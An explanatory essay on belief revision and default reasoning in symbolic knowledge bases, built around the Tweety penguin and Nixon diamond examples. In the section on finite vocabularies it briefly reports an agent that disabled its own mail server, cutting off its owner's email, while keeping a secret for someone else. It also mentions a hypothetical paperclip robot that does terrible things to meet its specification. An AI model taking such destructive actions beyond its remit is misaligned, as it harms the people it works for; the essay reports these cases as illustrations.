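# Belief revision in symbolic knowledge bases and robustness to unmodelled cases

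## What a knowledge base is and how it draws conclusions

A knowledge base is a store of explicit facts and rules from which a program draws conclusions by stated rules of inference. A fact describes a particular thing ("Tweety is a bird"), while a rule covers every case of some kind ("every bird flies"). Expert systems use knowledge bases to give advice in specialist fields such as medicine. Engineers call the approach symbolic because each piece of knowledge is a formal-language sentence that a person can read, check and delete.

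Belief revision is the study of how such a store should change when new information contradicts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it became a separate subject in the mid-1980s and grew out of earlier work by computer scientists on procedures for updating databases, and by philosophers on how scientific theories develop and when a change of belief is rational. The dominant theory dates from 1985 and is called AGM, after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Writers in the field call the sentences in the store "beliefs", meaning only that the program treats them as true.

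### From facts and rules to conclusions

Suppose a small zoo keeps a knowledge base to decide where its birds should live. It has four entries:

- Tweety is a bird.
- Rob is a bird.
- Every bird flies.
- Whatever flies needs a roofed enclosure.

Nobody has entered anything about Tweety's enclosure, so the program has to work it out. "Every bird flies" is a conditional with a blank, *x*: for any *x*, if *x* is a bird, then *x* flies. The program puts Tweety in the blank, finds the entry "Tweety is a bird", and concludes that Tweety flies. It then applies the enclosure rule in the same way and concludes that Tweety needs a roofed enclosure. A chain of steps like this is called a derivation, and the same two steps lead to the same conclusions about Rob.

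The standard for a derivation is logical consequence. A sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences if it is true in every possible situation in which all of them are true. Logicians write Cn(*A*) for the set of all logical consequences of *A*. A program may derive only some of these consequences. Gärdenfors notes in *Belief Revision* that what follows from a database depends in practice on its theorem-proving mechanism, but by design, the theory leaves out the quirks of any one mechanism.

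A set of sentences is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, which is a much weaker requirement than truth. The zoo's four entries are consistent because there could be a world in which every bird flies, even though some birds in our world don't. Belief revision theory deals with consistency, not truth, so a knowledge base can be wrong for years and pass every logical check until an observation contradicts it.

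### Listed beliefs and derived beliefs

The four entries form a belief base, a finite list of explicitly held beliefs. Adding everything that follows from them gives a belief set, which contains all its own logical consequences (*K* = Cn(*K*)). "Tweety needs a roofed enclosure" is in the zoo's belief set but not in its base.

Most of the sentences in a belief set are useless. If the set contains "Tweety is a bird", it also contains "Tweety is a bird or Rob is a fish", "Tweety is a bird or Rob is a teapot", and so on without end. Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *From Doyle to AGM*, that the belief set is infinite for any non-trivial starting list, so no program can write one out in full. Theorists keep the notion because it simplifies the logic. The philosopher Isaac Levi also interpreted a belief set more modestly, as what someone is *committed* to believing,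 whether or not they have ever thought of it.

A program naturally works on the base, and this choice matters when a belief has to be removed. A derived belief lasts only as long as the entries that support it, so two bases with exactly the same consequences can differ after the same correction. For example, a second zoo might have the same four entries plus a fifth, "Rob flies", which a keeper entered after watching Rob do it. The two bases have the same consequences, because "Rob flies" can be derived from the first. If "every bird flies" is deleted from both, the first base no longer implies anything about whether Rob flies, while the second still contains "Rob flies".

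The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example in which two people who agree come to disagree after learning the same fact. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Both therefore expect Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. To predict this difference, someone would need to know which beliefs each of them would rather keep, as well as their belief sets.

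### Tweety does not fly

A keeper now reports that Tweety does not fly. Tweety is a penguin, but the knowledge base has no category for penguins or flightless birds. Its vocabulary covers only being a bird, flying and needing a roofed enclosure. Apart from their names, it holds nothing that distinguishes Tweety from Rob, so the program derives the same conclusions about both. Tweety is an unmodelled case, meaning a situation that differs in a way that matters but that the system's facts, rules or categories do not distinguish.

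Suppose the keeper simply adds "Tweety does not fly". The base now implies both that Tweety flies and that it doesn't, and in classical logic an inconsistent set implies every sentence in the language. For example, "Tweety flies" implies that either Tweety flies or Rob is a fish. But Tweety does not fly, so Rob is a fish. The same argument works for any other sentence. Gärdenfors concludes that there is exactly one inconsistent belief set, the set of all sentences. Once a belief set becomes inconsistent, you can therefore no longer tell from it which sentences it contained before.

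A belief base handles a contradiction better than a belief set closed under logical consequence, because someone can still read through its five sentences and remove one. Many working programs only chain simple rules forwards, so they would not derive every possible sentence from a contradiction. Such a program would store both "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly", and would keep recommending a roof for Tweety even though Tweety is a penguin.

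### Why adding facts does not correct anything

The keeper's natural response is to enter more: Tweety is a penguin, and penguins do not fly. This does not help, because classical logic is monotonic. If every sentence in *A* is also in *B*, then every consequence of *A* is also a consequence of *B*:

if *A* ⊆ *B*, then Cn(*A*) ⊆ Cn(*B*).

"Tweety flies" follows from "Tweety is a bird" and "every bird flies". Whatever the keeper adds, those two sentences remain, so the derivation still goes through. We can also explain this in terms of situations. A new premise can only rule out some of the situations that the old premises allowed, so a sentence that was true in all of them is true in all that are left.

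This suits mathematics, where proving a new theorem should not invalidate an old one, but it does not match ordinary reasoning about birds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) also uses the Tweety example. People who hear that Tweety is a bird infer that it flies, and they withdraw the inference when they learn that it is a penguin or a kiwi. Logics that permit this treat "birds fly" as a default rule, which holds unless there is information to the contrary. The zoo's rule applies to *every* bird, so its conclusions remain even when more information is added.

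Correcting a knowledge base therefore requires deleting something from it. Inference never deletes, so the designer has to supply a separate operation. Dalal (1988) made this point about Tell, the operation through which a user passes information to a knowledge base. Tell is only for information consistent with what the knowledge base already contains, so it can't make corrections. Dalal added an operation called Revise, which takes a knowledge base and a sentence and returns a new knowledge base.

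Three operations have become standard. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a belief, along with enough others that it no longer follows from what remains. Revision adds new information and removes enough old beliefs to keep the set consistent. Expanding *K* by *p* is easy to define as Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}), the set of everything that follows from *K* and *p* together. Gärdenfors stresses that logic alone does not define contraction or revision in this way, because it does not determine which beliefs to remove.

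His example is a database which holds that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. Giving up any one of the four sentences would restore consistency. If we give up the sentence about European swans, we still have to decide which of its consequences to keep, such as "all European swans except the one caught in the trap are white".

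The zoo is in the same position. It could deny that Tweety is a bird, but that would be false. It could drop "every bird flies", but then it could no longer derive that Rob needs a roof. Or it could keep only the consequence "every bird except Tweety flies", but that fails when a second penguin arrives. Choosing among these requires something beyond logic, such as a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant one is to give them up.

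### A wrong belief or a changed world

So far, the knowledge base has been wrong about a world that did not change. A knowledge base can also go out of date when the world changes. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), argued that no one set of rules suits both situations. They use "revision" for taking in new information about a static world, and "update" for bringing the knowledge base into line with a world that has changed, as when Joe gets a 5% pay rise or a robot acts on its surroundings. Tweety never flew, so the keeper's report calls for a revision. If Tweety had flown until last week and then broken a wing, the report would call for an update, because the knowledge base would have been right until then and there would be no old mistake to find.

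*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example of how the distinction affects which conclusions follow. Someone stands outside two rooms, A and B, and believes that the lights are either on in both or off in both. In one version, a camera in Room B shows that the light there is on, and nobody has entered either room. The observer should conclude that the light in Room A is on as well. In the other version, the observer sees a robot enter Room B, where a motion sensor switches the light on if it was off. The observer again comes to believe that the light in Room B is on, but learns nothing about Room A.

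This happens because revision and update have different rules for keeping old beliefs. Revision must keep all of them as long as the new information does not contradict them. "The light in B is on" is compatible with "the two lights are in the same state", so revision keeps the older belief, and it follows that the light in Room A is on too. Update must keep all the old beliefs only when the new sentence was already among them, since an event may have made an old belief false even if the new sentence does not contradict it.

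The formal difference between revision and update is smaller than the examples suggest. Bonanno shows that six of the eight AGM axioms for revision also hold for update, and that revision differs only in having stronger versions of the other two. But a program still has to be given the right operation, and the sentence it receives doesn't indicate whether a belief was mistaken or the world has changed.

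### Systems with no entry to delete

All of this depends on having sentences that someone can find and delete. A learned system has no list of such sentences. It is usually a neural network, which computes answers using adjustable numbers called weights. Larger networks have many billions of them. The network converts a question into numbers, combines these with its weights in layer after layer, and produces numbers that give the answer. Training uses a large body of examples to adjust the weights, a little at a time, so that the answers become less wrong. A network trained on enough text about birds will answer that robins fly and may well answer that penguins don't, but no single weight contains the rule "birds fly". The regularity comes from a great many weights acting together, and the same weights also affect answers that have nothing to do with birds. The network can be thought of as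 a mass of weak constraints, each of which counts for or against an answer and can be outweighed by others.

The Tweety example raises three questions. Why does a knowledge base make mistakes on cases its categories leave out, and would better rules, or more of them, prevent those mistakes? When an observation contradicts the knowledge base, which beliefs should it give up, and how many other conclusions has it already drawn from the wrong one? Would a system that learned from data handle the penguin or the keeper's correction any better?

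## Cases the model has no category for

The zoo's program recommended a roof for Tweety because nothing in its facts or rules distinguished Tweety from Rob. For a given question, such as whether a bird needs a roof, let *d*(*s*) be everything about a situation *s* that the program's facts and rules use to answer it. Suppose two situations *s* and *t* have different right answers but *d*(*s*) = *d*(*t*). If the program answers at all, it must give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong. A situation it gets wrong for this reason is an unmodelled case. Whether a case is unmodelled depends on the question, so a penguin would cause no trouble if the zoo only wanted to know how many legs its birds have.

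### Four ways to miss a case

Four different gaps can have this effect, and each needs its own repair.

- A missing fact. The zoo has a category for penguins and a rule that takes it into account, but nobody has entered that Tweety is a penguin. One new sentence is enough.
- A missing exception. The zoo has recorded that Tweety is a penguin, but its rule still covers every bird. Someone has to rewrite the rule.
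- A missing category. The zoo has no word for penguins or flightless birds, which is its actual position. Someone has to extend the vocabulary, go through all the birds again to enter which ones are penguins, and then rewrite the rules.
- A failed background assumption. "Whatever flies needs a roofed enclosure" makes sense only if the enclosures stand in the open air. If the zoo moves its birds into a large hall, Rob still flies and every entry about him is still correct, but he no longer needs a roof of his own.

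A failed assumption is the hardest of these to find, because it changes the right answer for every flying bird at once and someone who checks the entries bird by bird will see nothing wrong. Once someone notices the assumption and tries to express it, it becomes a missing category, because the knowledge base has no term for "indoor enclosure".

Under ordinary uncertainty, the program can express the true possibility but doesn't know that it is true. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes a database that covers four people and two cities, B and V. It holds that everyone is in B or V, that *a* is in B and that *b* is in V. For *c* and *d* the only answer is "B or V", and one more report about each person would settle which. But suppose *c* has left for a third city. A true report that *c* is not in B would then lead the program to conclude, wrongly, that *c* is in V.

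### When a missing entry counts as "no"

A program also needs a policy for questions that its entries do not settle. Under the open-world assumption, it accepts only what it can prove. Under the closed-world assumption, it treats whatever it cannot derive as false. If *D* is the database, Reiter defines the closed-world answers as those that follow from *D* together with

{¬*P*(*c*) : *P*(*c*) does not follow from *D*},

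that is, with the denial of every simple statement about a named thing that *D* does not imply. This saves a great deal of writing. An airline lists the flights it runs and leaves out the ones it doesn't, so if no entry has Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a clerk can conclude that it does not.

Reiter gives the example of a school database with four teachers (*a*, *b*, *c* and *d*) and three students (A, B and C). It records that *a* teaches A and B, *b* teaches B, and *c* teaches C. The closed-world answer to the query "Who does not teach B?" is *c* and *d*. The open-world answer is nobody, because the database contains no statement that anyone does *not* teach someone. To get the expected answer on the open-world reading, the school would also have to enter the negative facts. There are twelve teacher-student pairs and four positive entries, so it would have to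 enter eight negative facts. In a realistic database, the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones.

Now suppose that *d* began teaching B this morning and the office has not yet entered it. The closed-world answer is still *c* and *d*. It is right about *c* and wrong about *d*, but the two look alike in the database. The open-world program names neither, so it avoids the mistake about *d* but also misses the correct answer about *c*.

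Reiter says the closed-world assumption should be used only when there are no gaps in our knowledge of the domain. He thought most applications met this condition. An airline plausibly does because it decides which flights exist, but a zoo may have gaps in its knowledge of which birds can fly because it doesn't decide that.

Using the closed-world assumption to repair the zoo's rule can produce a contradiction. Suppose the zoo adds the category "penguin" and replaces "every bird flies" with "every bird that is not a penguin flies". Applied to Tweety, the new rule means "Tweety is a penguin or Tweety flies". If nobody has entered that Tweety is a penguin, the program can prove neither half, so the assumption adds the denial of both, which contradicts the rule. Reiter gives the same example in abstract form, with a database that contains only "*Pa* or *Pb*". He also proves that the assumption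 never makes a consistent database inconsistent if the database consists of Horn clauses, which are statements with at most one unnegated part when written in "or" form. "Every bird flies" is a Horn clause ("*x* is not a bird or *x* flies"), but the repaired rule is not.

The programming language Prolog, in which "not" means "not provable", avoids the contradiction by using the rule in one direction only. It looks for a proof that Tweety is a penguin, finds none, and concludes that Tweety flies. Tweety, a penguin, therefore still gets a roof because that fact is missing. An open-world program with the same rule would reach no conclusion about Tweety, but it would also reach none about Rob until someone entered that Rob is not a penguin.

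Neither policy helps with the original knowledge base, because "Tweety flies" follows from two explicit entries and is therefore proved under both. The open-world assumption protects against missing facts, but a program cannot leave a question open if it lacks the vocabulary to express it.

### Preconditions that never run out

McCarthy shows in *Circumscription* (1980) that a program that acts only on what it can prove quickly becomes impractical. A rowboat can be used to cross a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken, and compatible with each other, and anyone can go on adding requirements like these. A rule that lists them becomes almost impossible to apply, since the program must prove each one, and the list is still incomplete. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem.

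McCarthy illustrates the problem with a well-known puzzle, in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Computer programs usually represent each state by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. McCarthy imagines someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't exclude one either. If you exclude bridges, the person suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When you give up and explain the solution, the person objects that the boat might leak, or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

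Nothing he suggests contradicts the puzzle as stated, so the three-number representation does not follow from the text. Anyone who uses it has assumed that nothing else matters.

McCarthy proposes a rule of conjecture called circumscription. The program's rule becomes "a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it", and the program conjectures that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If those facts come to include a leak, the program withdraws its conclusion that the boat can be used. This approach requires the language to have a category for "something wrong with the boat", which McCarthy admits will be technically difficult and philosophically problematic.

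This makes the rule usable, but it does not supply missing facts. If the zoo wrote "a bird flies unless something prevents it" and had no entry about penguins, its program would conjecture that nothing prevents Tweety from flying. McCarthy describes the method's conclusions in general as conjectures that the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. In a river-crossing puzzle, everybody accepts by convention that the relevant facts have been given, but a person crossing a real river should treat this as a hypothesis.

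Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) makes the more radical claim that no finite set of logical expressions can state an intention in a way that nothing could later defeat. "It's a cat" is a good reason to conclude "it has four legs", but it stops being one when you add "it lost a leg". A logician might say the original inference had an unstated premise, that the cat has lost no legs, but the essay argues that such premises never run out. Its example is a robot with a proof that it meets the specification "make paperclips", which then does terrible things to get the materials. Like McCarthy's argument, this one rests on examples, and neither proves that every everyday rule has endless exceptions. But nobody has written down the complete conditions for using a rowboat, and similar examples are very easy to produce.

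### The argument, premise by premise

The case against fixed categories now looks like this:

1. The vocabulary of a knowledge base is finite.
2. The world contains differences that matter to the answer and that this vocabulary does not express.
3. A rule applies to a thing only because of the categories the thing falls under.
4. So some conclusions are wrong, and nothing inside the system marks them.

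The model's vocabulary is finite, but it can still separate infinitely many kinds of thing if it includes numbers, such as weight in grams. With only three yes-or-no categories, it can separate at most eight. Whether the vocabulary separates the right kinds matters more than how many it separates.

So the argument depends mostly on the claim that the world contains relevant differences that the vocabulary misses. This is false in some domains, such as chess, where a program can represent everything that determines whether a move is legal. For rivers and zoos, the evidence for the claim is that people keep thinking of new cases. The fact that a program is much smaller than the world also makes the claim likely, but doesn't prove it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its environment must be smaller than the environment, and so cannot store an accurate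 and detailed model of it. But the details it leaves out may have no bearing on who needs a roof. Demski and Garrabrant also allow that a small agent might have the true physics and starting conditions of its world, but be able to work out only a rough version of the consequences.

A rule that names Tweety still fails for the second penguin. The zoo could instead replace its yes-or-no categories with scores. This helps only if the scores reflect something that distinguishes penguins from robins, because the program will treat birds with the same scores alike.

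This conclusion needs two qualifications. First, an unmodelled case leads to a wrong answer only if it turns up and the program answers it. Second, later evidence may mark the answer as wrong, as the keeper's report did when it contradicted "Tweety flies". This was possible partly because the vocabulary happened to include "flies". If Tweety were also suffering from the heat, no report that the program could take in would contradict anything it holds on the subject, because the zoo's language has no term for temperature. An error therefore goes unmarked until there is contrary evidence that the system's vocabulary can express.

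One objection is that all this applies to learned systems as well, since they are finite too and no training set contains every situation. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the general problem in a setting where the environment is a computation that also simulates the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a practical example, in which an agent built on a language model was trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password, but it disabled its own mail server, apparently without taking into account that its owner would lose email too. The paper compares this with the frame problem, the difficulty, in early rule-based systems, of stating everything that an action changes and leaves unchanged.

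Learned classifiers are finite too, so finiteness doesn't distinguish symbolic systems from them. The two may still differ in the input they receive. A photograph of Tweety shows a penguin's shape even if no one has defined "penguin", while the entry "Tweety is a bird" omits that detail. Experiments are needed to determine whether learned classifiers make good use of the extra detail on unfamiliar inputs.

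### Giving the program an "unknown" option

If a program for diagnosing faulty equipment relies on a list of the ways a part can fail, it will misdiagnose any part that fails in some other way. De Kleer and Williams addressed this in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (1989) by giving every component an extra "unknown" mode, which makes no predictions, so no observation can conflict with it.

De Kleer and Williams's program Sherlock diagnosed digital circuits. One component of these circuits is the inverter, which should turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Sherlock allowed an inverter four modes: good, stuck at 1, stuck at 0, and unknown. Suppose an inverter has a fault that is not on the list and simply copies its input. An engineer feeds it a 0 and gets a 0. This rules out "good" and "stuck at 1", and a program without the unknown mode would now wrongly report that the inverter is stuck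 at 0. The engineer then feeds it a 1 and gets a 1, which rules out "stuck at 0" and leaves only "unknown". According to de Kleer and Williams, earlier programs in this position either started requesting useless measurements or gave up.

Sherlock also attaches probabilities to the modes. Since the unknown mode predicts nothing, the program gives every possible reading the same probability under it, which is one half in a digital circuit. Suppose "stuck at 0" starts with probability 0.009 and "unknown" with 0.001. After the first test their weights are 0.009 and 0.0005, so "unknown" has a probability of about 5%. The second test rules out "stuck at 0", which raises "unknown" to 100%. Any listed mode that keeps predicting the readings correctly becomes more probable relative to "unknown", so the program resorts to "unknown" only when the alternatives have failed.

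An "unknown" mode answers the claim that nothing inside the system can mark an unmodelled case, but it has limits. It identifies the part to replace but doesn't predict what that part will do next. It also has to be attached to something in the model. In *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models*, Kuhn and de Kleer describe faults in which every component meets its specification and the failure comes from how several of them interact. An "unknown" mode for each component would locate such a fault wrongly, because no single component is at fault. Listing every possible interaction fault would again assume that somebody knows them all.

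In the zoo example, the equivalent would be a rule that every bird is either a normal bird, which flies, or a bird of unknown kind. When the keeper reports that Tweety does not fly, the program can classify Tweety as "unknown kind" and avoid the contradiction. Before the report, it has no evidence for that classification, and if birds of unknown kind are rare, it will keep recommending a roof.

### Probabilities over the wrong hypotheses

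McCarthy's discussion of the river puzzle suggests that a program would still have this problem even if it reasoned with probabilities throughout. Some people had proposed treating the bridge as merely improbable. McCarthy replied that we settle on the normal interpretation before we think of bridges or sea monsters, so we never list the possibilities that would need probabilities.

The same difficulty has a precise form in Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and updates on evidence *e* by the rule

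*P*(*h* | *e*) = *P*(*e* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / *P*(*e*).

Realizability is the assumption that the truth is one of the hypotheses and starts with a probability above zero. When this assumption is false, the probabilities still add up to 1, but they are all assigned to false hypotheses.

Suppose the zoo wants to know what share of its newly arriving birds can fly, and considers only two hypotheses, 70% and 30%, which it gives equal probability. The true share is 50%. Each flying bird multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each flightless bird multiplies them by 3/7. When flying birds are *n* ahead, the odds are (7/3)ⁿ to 1, or nearly 4,800 to 1 when *n* is ten. But because the true share is 50%, flightless birds will eventually be ten ahead, and later flying birds will be again. The reasoner will keep switching from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

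Demski and Garrabrant point out that Bayesian reasoning keeps one guarantee even here. If a hypothesis *h* has prior probability π(*h*), the reasoner's overall prediction gives any sequence of evidence at least π(*h*) times the probability that *h* gives it. The reasoner's total loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happens, can therefore exceed that of *h* by at most log(1/π(*h*)). For the zoo's two hypotheses this is log 2, or one bit, however many birds arrive. So the reasoner predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis on its list, though even that hypothesis may predict poorly. Demski and Garrabrant also list failures that this guarantee doesn't prevent. The probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of an average may be arbitrarily far off, and the reasoner may fail to identify what causes what.

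A much longer list of hypotheses does not always help. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a computer program could generate, but AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if an AIXI agent's world contains a second one, the true environment is not on the first agent's list, and results that assume realizability no longer apply. Losing those guarantees does not mean that the agent fails. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a version of AIXI whose history comes from a process outside its own hypotheses. People had usually assumed without proof that this version fails, but the paper reports some positive results as well as negative ones.

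### Replacing the categories

Suppose someone at the zoo notices the gap and adds the category "penguin". How much work this takes depends on the formalism. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) defines the title term as how convenient it is to modify a set of facts to take account of new phenomena. He judges that ordinary language, used with human background knowledge, is much more elaboration tolerant than the formalisms of AI programs.

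A less obvious problem is that revising a belief can also make an old instruction ambiguous. Suppose the zoo had an instruction to keep a roof over every bird. While every bird in the model could fly, nobody needed to ask whether this meant every bird or only those that could get out. Once the model includes penguins, the two readings differ on whether penguins need a roof, and there is no way to tell from the old entries which one the zoo intended.

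*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens to an agent's goals when they refer to categories in its world model and that model is replaced. Its example is an agent built on classical physics, with the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the new model at all. The agent then can't evaluate its goal.

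De Blanc proposes translating the agent's values from the old model to the new one. If *U* assigns a value to each state of the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states, then applying φ and then *U* gives a value to every new state. He chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model simulates both the results of actions and the agent's observations in the other as accurately as possible.

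He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five places. The search for φ got stuck in several inferior solutions, but the best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one. It matched the exact middle of the new corridor with each of the two old middle places with a probability of about one half. Translated this way, the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, which is what most people would expect.

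De Blanc's claim that converting from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information holds for the ends of the corridor but not for the middle. An agent in the middle of the five places returns there with a probability of only about 0.28, and otherwise nearly always lands on an adjacent place. De Blanc also says that the method is ad hoc, works only for finite-state models, and takes too much computation for large ones. The end places in the corridor keep their role when the model changes, but it is much less clear what φ should do with "every bird" when the old model never separated birds from things that fly.

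### Claims that are partly true

In *Frames in context*, Ngo objects to treating beliefs as simply true or false, as the discussion so far has done in calling "every bird flies" false because of a missing category. He points out that most everyday claims are "kinda true", such as that cats are mostly carnivorous or that Bob is tallish. Darwin's theory had gaps and mistakes but was still far better than its rivals, and Newtonian mechanics is less true than relativity but close enough for many uses. Ngo argues that high-level descriptions of the world always rely on simplifications, so sorting them into true and false misses what is good about them. He makes the same objection to Bayesian hypotheses, which exclude one another, whereas two useful models can overlap and both be partly right.

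On this view, adding "penguin" makes a rough model slightly more accurate rather than turning a false model into a true one. The view fits the qualification problem well, since other exceptions remain, such as injured robins and newly hatched chicks.

Ngo admits that a degree of truth is harder to define. He imagines an economist who predicts the effects of many climate policies well and an environmentalist who gets a few large questions right, and he sees no single scale on which to compare them. A commenter on the essay replied that predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs, already measures this by the size of a model's prediction errors. Ngo found the comparison useful but doubted that it covers explicit reasoning and planning.

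Degrees of truth would make the zoo's rule more accurate, since "birds mostly fly" describes birds better than "every bird flies". But the zoo still has to decide whether to build a roof. If the program's only information about Tweety and Rob is that both are birds, "mostly" applies equally to both, and the program will give them the same kind of enclosure.

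## Rules with exceptions

In classical logic, "birds mostly fly" implies nothing about Rob or any other particular bird. Around 1980, logicians built systems in which a program can use such a rule to conclude that Rob flies, and take the conclusion back if told that he is an exception.

If the rule itself lists the exceptions, the program has to rule out each one before concluding that Rob flies. Reiter (1978), in *On Reasoning by Default*, proposed instead letting the program draw this conclusion if it fails to prove that Rob is an exception.

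### Default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, developed the idea into a full system called default logic. A default rule has three parts:

α : β / γ.

Here α is the prerequisite, β is an assumption that must be consistent with everything the program believes, and γ is the conclusion. The zoo's rule becomes

bird(*x*) : flies(*x*) / flies(*x*).

In words, if *x* is a bird, and nothing the program believes implies that *x* does not fly, conclude that *x* flies.

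Suppose the zoo replaces "every bird flies" with this default and keeps its other three entries. The program finds the prerequisite, "Tweety is a bird". It then checks whether its beliefs imply that Tweety does not fly, and they don't. So it concludes that Tweety flies and, by the strict rule about enclosures, assigns him one with a roof.

The zoo adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly. The prerequisite still holds, but "Tweety does not fly" now follows from the entries, so the assumption fails the check. The program withdraws "Tweety flies" and no longer has a reason to require a roof. It still concludes that Rob flies. The same two additions would have produced a contradiction under the strict rule, but with this rule nobody has to delete anything.

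The check is circular because the defaults the program may apply depend on its beliefs, which in turn depend on the defaults it has already applied. Hanks and McDermott (1986) point out in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* that a logic's theorems are whatever its inference rules produce, yet this inference rule refers to what is *not* a theorem.

Default logic deals with the circularity by testing candidate sets of beliefs. The test for a candidate *E* starts from the zoo's entries and keeps adding whatever follows from them, either by ordinary logic or by a default whose assumption is consistent with *E*. If the result is exactly *E*, *E* is called an extension. Before any entry about penguins is added, the set consisting of the entries, "Tweety flies", "Rob flies" and their consequences passes this test. A set containing "Tweety does not fly" fails. It blocks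 the default for Tweety, but nothing produces "Tweety does not fly", so the result differs from *E*.

A program can't always check whether a default applies. Reiter points out that in a theory as rich as arithmetic, no general procedure can establish that a sentence is unprovable, so there may be no algorithm for this check. A program for a zoo with a fixed list of birds and a few yes-or-no categories avoids this problem because it can go through every possibility.

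### Circumscription

McCarthy's circumscription, the method that lets a program assume a boat is usable unless something prevents it, gives the same answers about Tweety. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, turns it into a general recipe using a predicate *ab*, for "abnormal". In simplified form, the zoo's rule would be

if bird(*x*) and not *ab*(*x*), then flies(*x*).

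This is a strict rule, and by itself it implies only that Tweety either flies or is abnormal. Circumscription adds the conjecture that no more things are abnormal than the facts require. It considers only the situations in which all the entries are true and the set of abnormal things cannot be made smaller, and its conclusions are whatever is true in all of them. If the only facts are that Tweety and Rob are birds, nothing needs to be abnormal, so the program concludes that both fly. Once the zoo adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, Tweety has to be abnormal but Rob does not, so the program still concludes that Rob flies.

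In McCarthy's actual rules, a thing is abnormal *in some aspect*. Otherwise a penguin, which is abnormal because it cannot fly, would also be an exception to "birds normally have feathers", and the program could no longer conclude that the penguin has feathers.

The designer also has to choose which facts the program may vary when it looks for the least abnormality. McCarthy lets it vary which things fly but not which things are birds. His full set of rules treats birds as exceptions to a broader rule that things do not fly. If the program could also vary which things are birds, penguins, ostriches and canaries, it could eliminate abnormality by concluding that there are no birds, provided no entry names a particular bird.

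### When defaults disagree

The standard example of a conflict is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose a program has one default that Quakers are normally pacifists and another that Republicans are normally not pacifists. If it applies the Quaker default first, it concludes that Nixon is a pacifist, and the Republican default then fails its check. If it applies the Republican default first, the Quaker default fails instead. The result is two extensions, one for each answer. Writers call this the Nixon diamond, after the diagram with Nixon at the bottom, his two groups at the sides and "pacifist" at the top.

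In 1978, Reiter called it unacceptable for a theory's conclusions to depend on the order in which the program derives them. His finished logic instead allows several extensions. According to Hanks and McDermott, he thought of default reasoning as choosing one extension and working within it until new information forces a change. They object that a program has no way to isolate a single extension, and they accept a conclusion only if it is in every extension. Under this cautious policy, the program draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. Circumscription similarly yields the conclusion that Nixon is either an abnormal Quaker or an abnormal Republican.

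Withholding judgement seems right for Nixon, but it can be wrong for Tweety. Suppose the zoo changes "penguins do not fly" into a default, since even this rule might have exceptions. (In *A Bird Can Fly*, a 1982 draft, McCarthy imagines ostriches flying in low gravity and dense air.) Tweety is both a bird and a penguin, so there are again two extensions, and the cautious program cannot decide whether he flies. Most people would immediately conclude that he doesn't, because penguins are a kind of bird, so the rule about penguins is more specific. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) formalises this preference for specific knowledge. The preference doesn't settle Nixon's case, because neither of his two groups, Quakers and Republicans, is a subclass of the other.

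Another option is for the designer to rank the defaults. Antoniou's tutorial on default logic covers both static and dynamic priorities. McCarthy makes a more local repair by adding that penguins are abnormal in the aspect that the bird rule uses. This turns off the bird rule for penguins, and the penguin rule then determines whether they can fly. He also proposes minimising some kinds of abnormality before others, but had not worked out a general way of stating the priorities. A program may need such priorities even in a simple case. Plain circumscription can't determine whether an animal flies given only that it is a canary, that canaries normally fly and that things normally do not fly.

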